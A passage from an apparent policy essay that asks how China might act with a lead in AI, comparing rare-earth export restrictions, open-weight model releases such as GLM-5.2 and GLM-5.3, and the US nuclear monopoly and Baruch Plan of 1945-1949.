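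China used its advantage hard in response to American pressure and eased off when it got something in return. This fits conditional restraint well, and it also suggests that a China with the best AI models might ration foreigners' access to them. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. It also notes that researchers at a Chinese state academy describe a strategy of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

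Rationing might even look like caution, since it would keep dangerous models out of some hands, but the history of rare earths is a reason to check the motive. China defended its export quotas on these metals as conservation, and in 2014 the World Trade Organization rejected that defense after its panel found that the quotas served industrial policy. This history is little guide to how China would treat a danger to itself, because withholding magnets put foreign factories at risk, whereas a leader in AI would be taking risks with its own country.

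Open-weight models are the one part of AI where Chinese developers are arguably ahead. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. Its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models CAISI used for comparison, and they did not stop it from helping to build cyberattacks. Z.ai released its successor, GLM-5.3, in stages, which delayed the weights by only two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Still, Z.ai chose to wait even though it had many competitors.

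### America's four years alone

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. This is the best-known case of a country holding an outright lead in a catastrophic technology, and in some ways it is encouraging. President Truman did not use the bomb again, even when the Soviets blockaded Berlin in 1948. That July he also refused to give the military custody of the weapons, which stayed with a civilian commission.

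The United States was less willing to give up its lead. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere and the United States would eventually dispose of its bombs. The United States would have kept its weapons until the authority was in place, even as inspectors entered the Soviet Union. The Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed before any inspections, and the plan failed. During the talks the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific. If China led in AI, it might make similar offers, asking others to accept controls before it gave anything up.

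American restraint in building bombs was partly involuntary. The country had only about nine bombs at the end of 1946 and 13 a year later, because its reactors had problems and many of its scientists had gone home. Once production improved, the stockpile grew to about 170 in 1949. American leaders were also calm because they expected their nuclear monopoly to last longer than it did. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953.

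A leader in AI could not be so relaxed, because its rivals release new models every few months and a four-year lead would be extraordinary. The American case is also a poor guide to Chinese politics. Scientists campaigned openly in 1945 and 1946 against military control of atomic energy and helped persuade Congress. Chinese researchers who wanted to slow a national project would have to persuade officials in private.

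The end of the American nuclear monopoly may be the most useful part of the comparison. In October 1949 the US government's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, and some of them called the bomb a potential weapon of genocide. Truman overruled them in January 1950, five months after the Soviet test. The bomb's likely effects had not changed in those months, but the United States no longer had a monopoly. If China ever led in AI, the most dangerous time might come when the United States began to catch up.
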